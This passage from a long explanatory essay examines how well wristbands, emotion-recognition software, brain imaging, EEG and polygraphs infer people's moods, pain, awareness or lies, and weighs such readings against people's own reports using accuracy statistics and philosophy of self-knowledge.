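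AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. An AUC of 0.96 means that the model would rank 96 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

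However, most of this evidence comes from the same few people. Liu and colleagues included 16 studies, two of which tried to predict depressive episodes, and report that 11 used a public dataset called Depresjon. The correct number may be ten, since one of the 11 studied adolescents and is listed elsewhere in the review as having used closed data. Nine of the studies list the same 55 people, 23 of them depressed, and the review's total of 1,189 patients counts these people once per study.

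Two studies of the same 55 people also reached very different results. A study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues reached a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99 each, while a neural network in a study by Jakobsen and colleagues reached 0.65 and 0.78. The way each team counted cases may help explain the difference. Jakobsen and colleagues counted each person as one case, for a total of 55, while Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues cut each person's recording into many pieces, for a total of 3,574.

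Splitting one person's recordings between the training and test data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a depressed man gets up at five every morning. If Monday's recording is in the training data and Tuesday's is in the test data, a model can get Tuesday right by recognising his routine, without learning anything about depression. The numbers in the review don't prove that this happened, and Liu and colleagues suggest another reason for the near-perfect result, that the study used only night-time data. A buyer should still ask whether the people in a test were new to the model.

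Liu and colleagues also took all their pooled figures from internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. They conclude that the models cannot yet serve as an independent diagnostic tool. They found only two studies on predicting depressive episodes, with a pooled specificity of 0.65, which means that about a third of the cases without an episode would set off a false warning.

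Hehlmann and colleagues avoided the problem with the routine by putting all of a participant's data into either the training set or the test set, so each of the 85 people in the test was new to the model. They also checked how well a model performed without data from the watch, which more studies should do. Their data came from 95 outpatients in Trier, Germany, and 187 students in the Netherlands. One model's only input was which of these two groups a person belonged to.

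| Information the model used | AUC | Depressed people flagged (of 37) | Others cleared (of 48) | Correct in total (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch data only | 0.82 | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| Group only | 0.78 | 24 | 44 | 68 |
| Both | 0.85 | 26 | 43 | 69 |

A model that knows only which group each person belongs to can do no better than call every outpatient depressed and every student healthy. Even this crude rule has an AUC of about 0.78. In about 59 of every 100 random pairs of one depressed and one healthy person, the depressed person is an outpatient and the other is a student, so the model ranks them correctly. In about 38 pairs, both come from the same group and tie. Each tie counts as half, which adds 19 for a total of 78 out of 100.

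Two weeks of watch data raised the AUC to 0.82 but classified one fewer person correctly. The confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 0.96, so the result does not show that the watch data did better than the crude rule. The watch-based classification may even have relied partly on the same rule, since the outpatients were older than the students, lived in another country and presumably kept different hours. When the researchers controlled for age, the AUC fell to 0.71 and different measurements became the most important.

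Adding the watch data to group membership raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85, so the watch may provide information that group membership does not. In the test, however, adding the data produced one more correct answer among 85 people. Training the model on one group and testing it on the other would be more convincing, but Hehlmann and colleagues had too few depressed students and too few outpatients below the cut-off to do that well.

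Their published paper swaps the labels for sensitivity and specificity for all three models. For the model that used only the watch, it gives a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.73, but the counts in its next table, which appear above, give a sensitivity of 27 ÷ 37 = 0.73 and a specificity of 40 ÷ 48 = 0.83. The paper's description of the errors agrees with the counts.

The model therefore missed 10 of the 37 depressed people, more than a quarter. Hehlmann and colleagues write that it was better at identifying depression than at recognising its absence, but their counts show the opposite. The F1 score they report for the watch, 0.82, is the highest of the three but seems to have a similar fault. It is 0.75 when calculated for the depressed participants, against 0.74 for the group alone.

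### How many of the flags are right

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the band is right about people whose condition is already known. The nurse has to work out from a flag how likely the patient is to be depressed. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common depression is among the people who wear the band.

Suppose 1,000 people wear it and 100 of them are depressed. With Hehlmann and colleagues' corrected figures, the result would be as follows.

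| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 153 | 226 |
| Cleared | 27 | 747 | 774 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 226 flags, 73 are right, or about 32 per cent. In the researchers' own test, 27 of 35 were right, or 77 per cent. The model is the same, but 37 of the 85 people in the test were depressed, so there were far fewer healthy people to flag by mistake. If the labels in the paper had been correct, about 25 per cent of the flags in the larger group would be right.

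A shortcut for any base rate uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the person is depressed than if they are not. Here it is 0.73 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.3. Multiplying the odds of depression before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 100 depressed people to 900 others, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.3 gives odds of 0.48, which is a probability of 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or 32 per cent. In a clinic where 30 per cent of patients are depressed, the probability after the same flag would be about 65 per cent.

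The patient's score of 0.74 needs a similar correction. The clinic's software might have been trained on a group like Hehlmann and colleagues', in which 129 people were depressed and 153 were not. If 74 per cent of the people in that group with this score were depressed, the score corresponds to odds of 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85. Dividing by the group's own odds of 129 ÷ 153, or 0.84, gives 3.4, the factor by which the sensor data raise the odds. Where one in ten patients is depressed, the odds before using the sensor data are 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. Multiplying these by 3.4 gives odds of about 0.38 and a probability of 27 per cent, although the screen would still show 0.74.

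Better accuracy would help, though less than people tend to expect. With the pooled figures from Liu and colleagues, the same 1,000 people would produce 89 correct flags and 63 false ones, so 59 per cent would be right. Their review gives a figure of 76 per cent for a group in which one person in five is depressed. (It calls this a likelihood ratio, but it is the probability of depression after a flag.)

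The 32 per cent is probably too high for ordinary use, because Hehlmann and colleagues' sample had too few mildly unwell people, which makes the test look more accurate than it would be in practice. A thermometer would also look excellent if researchers tried it only on people with high fevers and people with none. In a general clinic, many patients fall in between, like someone who has slept badly for a fortnight and is a bit low, so missed cases and false alarms are both more likely. As a hypothetical example, if sensitivity fell to 0.60 and specificity to 0.75, only 21 per cent of the flags would be right.

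Whether this is good enough depends on how the flag is used. In the example, a flag raises the chance of depression from 10 per cent to 32 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to between 3 and 4 per cent. A flag could justify asking a patient nine more questions, but not recording that she is depressed, because that record would be wrong about two times out of three.

### Differences between groups

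A single overall accuracy figure can hide the fact that a system works much worse for some people than for others. The best-known example dates from 2018, when Lauren Rhue ran portraits of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when their smiles were equally broad. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

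Rhue had no record of what any of the players felt, so her study cannot show how often the programs were wrong. But the players were alike in age, sex and dress, and it seems unlikely that the Black players were angrier than other players with the same smile. The result applies to two products of that time, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion labels from its program. A current product may be better or worse, so a buyer should repeat Rhue's comparison on it, which would take little effort.

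Newer studies often could not detect such a gap if there was one. Nierula and colleagues tested their system on two people. Hehlmann and colleagues studied mostly German and Dutch participants and did not collect information on immigration history.

An essay on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website says that Westerners who see a posed face and a list of emotion words choose the expected word about 85 per cent of the time, and that the rate is lower in Eastern cultures. She adds that the evidence for universal expressions no longer holds when researchers change the test slightly. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (2022) cites earlier work that found observers read expressions better on faces from their own cultural group. The paper also found that facial movements differ between image collections from different countries. A program trained on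 one country's collection may therefore have learned some of that country's habits of expression.

The experiment across North America, Europe and Japan found that facial movements had largely the same meaning in all three places, but that many expressions were more nuanced in Japan. This fits reasonably well with the 70 per cent overlap that Cowen and colleagues found across the world. A program trained on broad American smiles might rate a pleased customer in Osaka as indifferent. Even a program built on what expressions have in common will make more mistakes in some places than in others.

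Developers can try to reduce this problem when they collect labels. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), participants photographed themselves copying the expressions in 4,659 images, which produced 423,193 new pictures. People in six countries rated the expressions on 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers assigned the expressions at random, so they could separate the meaning of an expression from the looks of the person making it. Rhue's result suggests confusion between the two. Because the participants were copying expressions, the method can show what an expression means to people in a given country but not what a particular person feels.

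Differences within a country can matter just as much. *Mismatching Expressions* (2026) compared the faces of autistic and non-autistic people as they expressed anger, happiness and sadness, and found that expressions could look more or less intense depending on the part of the face. The researchers tracked points on the face instead of using emotion-detection software, partly because others had criticised its accuracy. They did not test how a commercial program would handle the difference, but a program trained mainly on non-autistic faces has had few examples of how anger looks on someone like Jodie, whose friend misunderstood her pacing.

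The main worry with wristbands is skin tone, because the pigment in darker skin absorbs more of the light that an optical pulse sensor relies on. Hehlmann and colleagues warn that both heart rate accuracy and the amount of missing data may vary with skin tone. Their study excluded anyone missing more than half of the data for any measurement. If bands record more gaps on darker skin, a rule like this excludes more dark-skinned people. That could make the problem harder to notice, because the published accuracy then describes the people on whom the sensor works.

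## How much authority people have over their own states

If a patient says she is fine, it would normally be odd, and rather rude, to answer "no, you aren't". Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing of what people sincerely say about their own states. The term covers three claims that are easily confused. The first is that people cannot be wrong about their own states. The second, which is weaker, is that they can be wrong but usually know better than anyone else. The third is that others owe them the final word whether or not they know better. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, uses "authority" only for the deference in the third claim and treats self-knowledge as a separate puzzle. The difference matters to a nurse because a very good sensor could show that the patient doesn't know best without settling who should have the final word.

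### Being wrong about oneself

Few philosophers today, if any, think that people are infallible about all their mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). In one of its examples, Kate sincerely but falsely reports that she distrusts her mother, because her therapist told her so and she trusts him. A wristband could have the same effect. A patient who sees "probable depressive state" on the screen may start to describe herself as depressed, and her report will then agree with the reading without being independent evidence for it. A nurse would do better to ask how she feels before showing her the score.

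A more careful version limits infallibility to what people notice when they attend to their present experience. Pain is the best example. Many philosophers think a sensation is exactly as it feels, so nobody can feel as if they are in agony without being in agony. But people who report a sensation also have to classify it, as William James argued, and they can misclassify it. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, points out that people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles.

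Some statements about oneself, such as "I'm thinking", can't be false, but "I'm not angry" can be. Schwitzgebel considers the infallibility of statements like "I'm thinking" trivial. "I'm speaking" is also true whenever someone says it, and nobody has to look inward to get it right.

### Knowing better than others

The most widely accepted view in philosophy is that people's knowledge of their own states is not certain but is more secure than their knowledge of the world around them. Schwitzgebel thinks even this is far too generous, and argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience, including when they reflect on it calmly and at length.

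In his most familiar example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He honestly looks for the anger, finds none, and says so. He tells the reader that he is wrong, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects. If that is true, a face can sometimes be better evidence than a sincere denial. But the story assumes that she was right, and she had much more to go on than his face, since she knew him and knew about the dishes.

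His evidence about vision is better because readers can try it themselves. Most people think they see a fairly wide area sharply. But if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side at arm's length, they can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost in the centre. Sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at that distance. The test shows what people can see, not what their experience is like, but after some practice most of the people Schwitzgebel has talked to decide that their experience is blurry outside the centre too. He also describes a 2002 seminar where philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from mental images and emotions. At the end, seventeen said it does and eight disagreed. Unless minds differ enormously, a good number of these philosophers were wrong about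 their own experience of thinking.

These questions are all about the structure of experience, though, and the nurse isn't asking any of them. Someone may be unable to say whether her sadness is in her chest or her head and still know she is sad, much as people recognise a friend's voice even if they can't describe it. Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a really vivid pain. His examples give good reason to doubt a person who insists she is tired and not irritable, but much less reason to doubt one who says she is in despair.

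Whether a person knows her own state better than a sensor does also depends on how accurate the sensor is. A person who is right about her mood seven times out of ten is an unreliable source, but she is still the best one available if the wristband is right six times out of ten. Doubts about introspection don't make sensors any more accurate. If the Dutch students' reports of stress were unreliable, that may partly explain why Garmin's scores hardly matched them, but it doesn't mean the watches were right.

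How accurately people report their own states depends on the question. In a well-known 1977 paper described in the Encyclopedia, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported that people who chose among identical products explained their choice by quality, when position on the table had apparently decided it. Their mistake was about the reason for their preference, and Wilson later accepted that the studies did not cover people's access to their current states. So a patient may be right that she is exhausted but wrong that the neighbours are the cause. A depression questionnaire is also partly a test of memory, because it asks about the past two weeks. A patient is probably the best source on whether her back hurts now, but an accelerometer may well be more accurate about how many nights she slept badly.

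Some philosophers think that people have to interpret themselves to know what they want, and perhaps also what they feel. In an example from Krista Lawlor that the Encyclopedia retells, a woman standing by her son's crib finds herself thinking "have another". She doesn't know whether this is a real wish or a daydream, so she imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. If self-knowledge works like this, a sensor could add to the evidence a person uses, as Jodie's wristband might have done for her. The person would still have thoughts and feelings to go on that nobody else can observe.

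Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so sure about their own states because no one ever shows them decisive evidence that they are wrong. A definite score on a screen may look like such evidence even when developers have tested the system only against other people's reports.

### An argument from the limits of measurement

It would be convenient if people could keep the final word without anyone having to prove that they know best. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to establish this from statistics and one explicit moral premise. He calls the conclusion affective sovereignty. The argument runs as follows:

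1. The meaning of an emotional expression is the distribution of labels that people drawn at random from a population would give it under fixed instructions.
2. Some disagreement remains however many people label the expression, and nobody can estimate it adequately for a single case from a realistic number of labels.
3. If a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody may treat its output as settling that quantity.
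4. Only the person who has the emotion has privileged access to the context, history and goals that give it meaning, and labels imposed from outside can distort how she understands herself.
5. The final say over the meaning of the emotion therefore belongs to her.

Inoshita gives the example of a text that five annotators label. Two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". One of the measures of disagreement he uses is

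D = 1 − Σθ_c²

where θ_c is the share of the population that would choose label c. D is the probability that two people picked at random would choose different labels. The five votes give 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64. Inoshita shows that small samples make disagreement look smaller, on average, than it is. And if annotators can choose among more than twenty labels, five votes leave most labels with none, so it is impossible to tell whether the population is really divided or the sample was just unlucky.

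A system may output "confused" with high confidence even when annotators disagreed about the case. Inoshita's main practical point is that this confidence doesn't show that the case is clear. He is right about many products, because their developers kept only the majority label and discarded the disagreement. But he goes too far when he treats a well-calibrated confidence score as independent of the disagreement. If developers calibrated the score against every annotator's vote, 95 per cent of the votes on cases scored 0.95 would be for the predicted label, and at most one in ten of those cases could be evenly split. Inoshita leaves it to future work to find out how often real systems are confident about divided cases.

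The argument has a gap between its second and third premises. The statistics concern realistic numbers of annotators, while the moral premise applies to a system that cannot recover the quantity even in principle. Inoshita himself defines the distribution as what the observed shares approach as the number of annotators grows without limit. With five annotators, a share of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 43 percentage points, but with 1,000 the margin is about 3 points. Multiplying D by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of annotators, also removes its bias exactly. For the five votes, this gives 0.64 × 5/4 = 0.80, which is still imprecise but no longer too low on average. Cost stops a company from asking 1,000 people about every message.

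Inoshita calls part of the uncertainty irreducible because adding more annotators will never make a divided population agree. But a system that reported "40 per cent confused, 40 per cent disappointed, 20 per cent neutral" could be exactly right about such a population. It would have recovered the quantity, so the third premise would not apply to it. Inoshita recommends that systems show such distributions instead of a single label.

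He anticipates the objection that the third premise assumes what he wants to prove, and answers with the example of a scale marked in grams. Everyone agrees that its display can't settle a difference of less than a gram, and the example has nothing to do with emotion. This is a fair defence of the premise, but a shop that needs more precision can buy a finer scale, and the first scale's failure doesn't give anyone else the right to declare the weight.

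The step from the annotators to the subject is weaker still. Suppose the woman who wrote the message knows she was disappointed. The split among strangers shows that her message was unclear to them, even though her feeling was clear to her. She probably doesn't know how 1,000 strangers would label it either. If the quantity in question is the distribution of their labels, the third premise disqualifies her along with the machine, and the best authority would be whoever had polled the strangers. To give her the final say, Inoshita has to change the quantity from strangers' labels to what the message meant to her. His fourth premise does give a good reason to listen to her, since she knows the context, but that reason would be just as good if all the strangers had agreed.

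The argument protects people least when strangers agree about how a person feels. Inoshita accepts that a system may have limited authority when the remaining disagreement is negligible. Everyone who saw the miserable man smiling through his colleague's leaving party labelled him "happy". On this account, his own report of his feelings would count for less because he hid them so well.

A defender could argue that if onlookers disagree, what they can see is probably not enough to judge by, so someone who knows more should be heard. That is sensible, although onlookers may also disagree because they use words like "upset" differently. The argument supports asking the person, but not giving her the final say. It also doesn't apply to the nurse's wristband if the developers trained the software on patients' own questionnaires, because then no onlookers labelled the data.

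Some of Inoshita's other replies are more convincing. One objection is that emotion recognition only has to work on average. He answers that a car that changes its cabin sound because it judges the driver to be frustrated is acting on that individual driver. Another objection is that existing proposals for rights over the mind already cover his concern. He answers that those proposals mainly protect people from having their minds read or manipulated, whereas he asks who interprets the result once a machine has produced it. He also argues that his view doesn't make emotions unreal, because scientists define many real quantities relative to a measuring convention.

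Another objection comes from the theory of constructed emotion. If there is no fixed feeling for a sensor to detect, perhaps there is none for the person to detect either. Inoshita replies that a person's authority over her own states doesn't depend on observing anything. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, he compares it to the authority of someone who takes responsibility for her own attitudes. This comparison works well for beliefs and intentions, the main subject of accounts like Moran's, because people form them for reasons and can be asked to defend them. It works less well for a low mood that comes on for no apparent reason, because such a mood happens to a person, as an itch does, and she may be as puzzled by it as anyone.

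### An argument from autonomy

The phrase "affective sovereignty" comes from Kim, who bases the same norm on dignity and autonomy. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) describes a job candidate who was automatically rejected after software scored her "enthusiasm" as low in a video interview. She said she had been nervous, and that in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score. Kim objects that the label was given more weight than her own account, and this objection would apply even if the software were usually right.

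Kim also proposes a way to build the norm into software. A system normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Kim adds penalties for contradicting what the user says about herself and for manipulating her, so asking her is the system's best option when it is unsure. In simulations, the system's rate of contradicting users fell from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent, while it left about 70 per cent of decisions to the user.

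Those figures only weakly support the design. No people took part, although Kim plans a study with 48. If the rate covers all cases, a system that deferred at random in 70 per cent of them would contradict users even less often, in about 10 per cent of cases (32.4 × 0.3). Every contradiction also worsens the score, so a system that always agreed with its user would score perfectly, even if the user was deceiving herself.

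The moral argument does not depend on the simulations, and it avoids the main problem with Inoshita's argument. In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026), a reply to Inoshita, Kim welcomes the statistical argument but objects to making it the only basis for a person's authority over her own states. Kim argues that the spread of annotators' labels does not capture everything an emotion means to the person who has it, and that her standing should not disappear once the measured uncertainty falls below some threshold. A very reliable system might justify a warning, a question or limited action, but in Kim's view it still would not have the authority to decide what someone's emotional life means.

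It is hard to say what autonomy covers. A patient may refuse to have a broken arm set, but she doesn't get to decide whether it is broken. If "Are you depressed?" is a similar kind of question, autonomy gives her control over what happens next but not over the answer. Kim's position is more plausible because "meaning" can refer to more than which state a person is in. A widow who sleeps badly, cries most days and has stopped going out might say that this is grief and that she would be ashamed to feel anything else. A clinician may be right that she also meets the criteria for depression, but however good his sensors were, it would be strange for him to tell her what her sadness is about or whether she ought to want it gone.

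### Pain

Pain is a good test of how much authority people have over their own states, because the case for trusting a person's word is strongest there, yet people have practical reasons to want a substitute. Davis (2016), in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*, notes that pain is by definition subjective and that clinicians have usually established its presence by asking. She adds that some have considered an objective measure based on brain imaging, nicknamed a "painometer", because self-report has limits, especially for legal and insurance purposes.

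Such a device would have to measure pain itself rather than nociception, which is the nervous system's response to actual or threatened damage. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Under a general anaesthetic, nerves still respond to the surgeon's knife, but the patient feels nothing. A footballer may play on with an injury and sincerely deny that it hurts. Conversely, a person can feel pain in a leg amputated years ago.

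Automated pain recognition uses cameras to record grimaces and guarded movements, microphones to record groans, and electrodes to record muscle tension, heart rate and skin conductance. A model then sorts the recording into classes such as "no pain", "mild pain" and "severe pain". Most of the data come from experiments, such as applying heat to the skin, because good recordings of natural pain are hard to get. A model trained on brief, harmless heat may not recognise chronic back pain. People can also suppress a grimace, and a camera captures little of a patient who is lying face down or wearing bandages.

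Brain imaging also depends on self-report, though it seems more direct. A scanner records brain activity, but to find out which activity goes with pain, researchers must at some point ask people whether they hurt. The Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, says that identifying pain from a scan depends on earlier matches between scans and what people noticed in themselves. Davis also reviews how people differ in their perception of pain and in the brain circuits involved. So if a patient reports severe pain but her scan lacks the usual pattern, the scan alone can't rule out that she is an exception to it.

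The circularity argument applies here too, and it is stronger for pain than for depression. Later events can sometimes show that a report about depression was wrong, but back pain at a particular moment leaves far fewer traces. Whether the person has a reason to lie is a separate question, but a scan that cannot replace her report cannot easily show that she is lying.

Pain imaging can still be useful. Zhang, Gewandter and Geha (2022), in *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain*, say that chronic pain lacks quantitative tools for diagnosis and prognosis, and they expect brain imaging to change that. For example, if two patients both rate their pain at seven out of ten and a scan shows which of them a certain drug will help, the clinic could use the result to choose a treatment without contradicting either patient.

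For patients who cannot speak, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and people on a ventilator, trained staff usually judge pain from behaviour with the help of a checklist. This takes expertise and nobody can repeat it every minute, whereas software could watch continuously. The software would not be overruling the patient's word, so it should be compared with the bedside nurse, who also has to infer the pain from outside. But developers can check the software against self-report only in people who can give one, and a person with dementia may express pain differently from a healthy volunteer in a heat experiment. An alarm would be a good reason to check on the patient, but staff should not withhold pain relief from someone who is moaning just because the software hasn't detected pain. They should also check whether the patient can answer without speaking, for example by nodding.

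### From a feeling to a diagnosis or a decision

A person's sincere report of a passing feeling should normally settle what they feel, partly because people usually know best and partly because nobody has a better way to measure it. If a patient says she feels fine this morning, a wristband's low-mood score of 0.74 doesn't give the nurse good grounds to record that she feels low. The nurse can record both her words and the score, as long as the record makes clear which is which.

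She has less authority over the diagnosis, because it depends on more than how she feels. She can be right about her feelings and still be wrong about whether she is ill. Her denial counts for a great deal, since she is the main source on many of her symptoms. But her sister may know that she hasn't opened her post for a month, and a clinician may know that a thyroid disorder can produce the same symptoms.

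The same limit applies outside medicine. Software at a call centre may flag an agent as angry during a call. If he says he was concentrating, his manager should not record that he was angry. The manager can still listen to the recording and conclude that the agent was rude to the customer, because rudeness is conduct, over which the agent has no special authority. An employer should likewise listen to the job candidate's account of her nerves, but that account does not entitle her to the job.

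Deciding what to do about a person's state needs a justification beyond being right about that state. Kim's reply to Inoshita distinguishes the standing to interpret one's own emotion from the power to determine which interpretation is acted on, and the two can belong to different people. The nurse can accept everything the patient says about her mood and still offer her an appointment with a psychiatrist. The patient can decline the appointment even if she agrees with the diagnosis. An adult's right to refuse treatment ordinarily rests on the fact that it is her body and her life, so she doesn't have to show that the wristband is wrong before she refuses.

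## When self-report is missing, distrusted or unreliable

The nurse's patient can speak, has no obvious reason to lie, and is probably the best judge of how she feels. But a patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to answer, a suspect's answer is in doubt, and a tired driver may misjudge how close he is to falling asleep. In such cases someone has to choose between a sensor and a human observer, and the better choice depends on the case.

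### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors test whether someone with a brain injury is aware by asking them to do something, such as make a fist or look up. A patient who does nothing may be unaware, or may understand the request but be unable to move. Researchers check for the second possibility by repeating the request while recording brain activity. If the patient's brain responds to the commands but their body doesn't, researchers call the condition cognitive motor dissociation. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, an international panel of specialists preferred the plainer term covert awareness.

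In a 2019 study, summarised in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury*, Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University tested 104 unresponsive patients in intensive care. The team repeatedly told them to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. An algorithm searched each patient's EEG for a consistent difference in brain activity after the two instructions. Within four days of the injury, it had found such a difference in 15 per cent of patients. A year later, 44 per cent of these patients could manage on their own for up to eight hours a day, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

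The first group contained only about 16 people, but a later study of 193 patients found covert awareness in 27 of them, or 14 per cent. *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive Patients* reports that this awareness predicted recovery better than age, the cause of the injury or a standard severity score. These recoveries support the EEG result but don't prove it, because a less damaged brain might both produce clearer signals and heal better.

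*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from six centres that used EEG, functional MRI (which tracks blood oxygen in the brain) or both. Of 241 people who did not obey commands at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, did so in a brain test. Some of the 241 already showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among those whom the bedside examination classed as unconscious, the paper's percentages imply a lower rate of about 28 out of 140, or one in five.

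The study also included 112 people who visibly obeyed commands at the bedside. Only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, passed a brain test in the scanner or on EEG. The task is demanding because a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep going for minutes, perhaps while her alertness comes and goes. A researcher who has tried it in a scanner calls it hard in Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a patient who failed such a test but later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

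A failed test is weak evidence that a patient is unaware, whether the test is a bedside examination or a scan. A repeated response at the right moments is much stronger evidence of awareness, because little besides understanding would produce it. If either a patient's EEG or her hand reliably responds to commands, doctors should accept that as evidence of awareness, even when the other shows no response.

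Passing the brain test is stronger evidence that a patient is aware than failing it is that a patient is unaware. Suppose that 38 per cent of aware patients pass, as in Bodien and colleagues' study, and that 5 per cent of unaware patients pass by chance. A pass is then 7.6 times as probable in an aware patient as in an unaware one (0.38 ÷ 0.05), and a fail is 0.65 times as probable (0.62 ÷ 0.95). With these likelihood ratios, if the doctors had put the chance of awareness at 20 per cent, a pass would raise it to about 66 per cent, but a fail would lower it only to 14 per cent.

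The result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods on the EEGs of patients whom no researcher had asked to do anything, so every positive result was false. Seven methods flagged at most 6.9 per cent of patients, but the other three flagged about 14, 22 and 23 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 23 per cent, passing the test would raise the chance that the patient in the example is aware from 20 to only 29 per cent.

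Retesting makes false positives more likely unless the threshold allows for it. One method flagged 14 per cent of patients after one run and 63 per cent at least once in seven runs. Claassen's method did well, with 6.9 per cent in the first group of patients and 3.4 per cent in the second.

These figures come from methods that Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt from publications and public code. When they had two of the methods rebuilt again, the first and second versions often disagreed. Patients who hear commands without understanding them might also produce different rates. But at least one problem seems fixable. Changing how the method with the 23 per cent rate estimates random variation reduced its false positives to below 1 per cent in new patients. The corrected method still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between rest and imagined movement.

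Another of the three methods comes from a 2026 study at the University of Bath. Levante-EMV's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) reports that about 74 per cent of the patients reliably changed their brain activity by imagining movements. Some of the patients in the study had locked-in syndrome, so they were known to be aware. The rebuilt rule for admitting patients to training flagged 22 per cent of people who had received no instructions, but the rate fell to 2.3 per cent once Gorenshtein and colleagues added a check against chance that the Bath study also reports. A family told of a "positive" result should ask which checks the patient passed.

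Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes Claassen's newest study, in which patients tried to control a beeping tone through EEG and could hear the effect of their efforts. A recorded voice told them to speed up the beeps by trying to open and close their right hand, and to slow them down by stopping. According to Arab 48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), 13 of 41 unresponsive patients succeeded, including all eight in whom a separate test had found covert awareness. Four of the 13 regained consciousness before they left hospital, compared with one of the other 28. With only five recoveries in all, the link between success at the task and recovery is still uncertain.

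Other sensors may work too. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* used a portable device that shines light into the head and found a response in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients, though 14 of the study's 50 patients had no usable recording.

In Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), Claassen says he wants patients to be able to tell doctors whether they are in pain or hungry. If that works, patients will use the sensor to report how they feel, and doctors will have much less need to infer it.

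In the meantime, Hawkins, who works in palliative care, argues that staff should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious whatever the scan shows. Ignoring a conscious person is worse than talking to someone who can't hear. This is a good reason to explain procedures to every patient and to consider pain relief, which Hawkins says doctors must weigh against keeping the patient alert. The presumption helps less with decisions about life support, because it applies to every patient. A positive test gives information about a particular patient, but it doesn't mean that patient will recover well. Hawkins cites evidence that about 60 per cent of patients with covert awareness do not regain even partial independence.

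### Suspected lies

A suspect's claim that he isn't lying doesn't help anyone decide whether he is. People have looked for a bodily sign of lying for centuries. Around the time of the First World War, the Harvard researcher William Marston measured suspects' blood pressure. John Larson, a California police officer, soon added continuous recordings of pulse and breathing, and one of his protégés later added skin conductance. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), most polygraph tests still work much the same way. An examiner records the person's normal state, asks about the crime and looks for sudden changes.

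All of these changes have causes other than lying, and researchers know of no bodily response unique to it. An innocent suspect's pulse may jump because he fears the question that could send him to prison. Comparing his pulse with his own baseline accounts for a naturally fast heartbeat but not for this fear. Some newer systems measure signs of mental effort, on the theory that lying is harder than telling the truth. But recalling a confusing evening truthfully also takes effort, and a rehearsed lie may take very little.

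Emmanuel Mervilus, who worked at the port of Newark, offered to take a polygraph test when police accused him of robbery in 2006. His mother died days before the test, and he failed it while distraught. The officer who ran it told the court that he had never known the device to flag someone who later turned out to be truthful. A jury convicted Mervilus, and he served more than three years before an appeals court threw out the verdict. A second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes. The officer may have been sincere, because guilty people who pass seldom tell the police and innocent people who fail rarely get the chance to prove they were truthful, so examiners seldom learn that a result was wrong.

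In 2003, the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that the polygraph detects liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". That makes it a poor way to screen staff, because nearly all of them are honest. In the review's example, a test that caught eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees would also fail about 1,600 loyal ones.

Unaided human judgement is no better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises decades of research in which people distinguished lies from truths about as accurately as a coin toss, and professionals such as police officers did not do significantly better. People tend to assume that others are honest, so they recognise true statements better than false ones.

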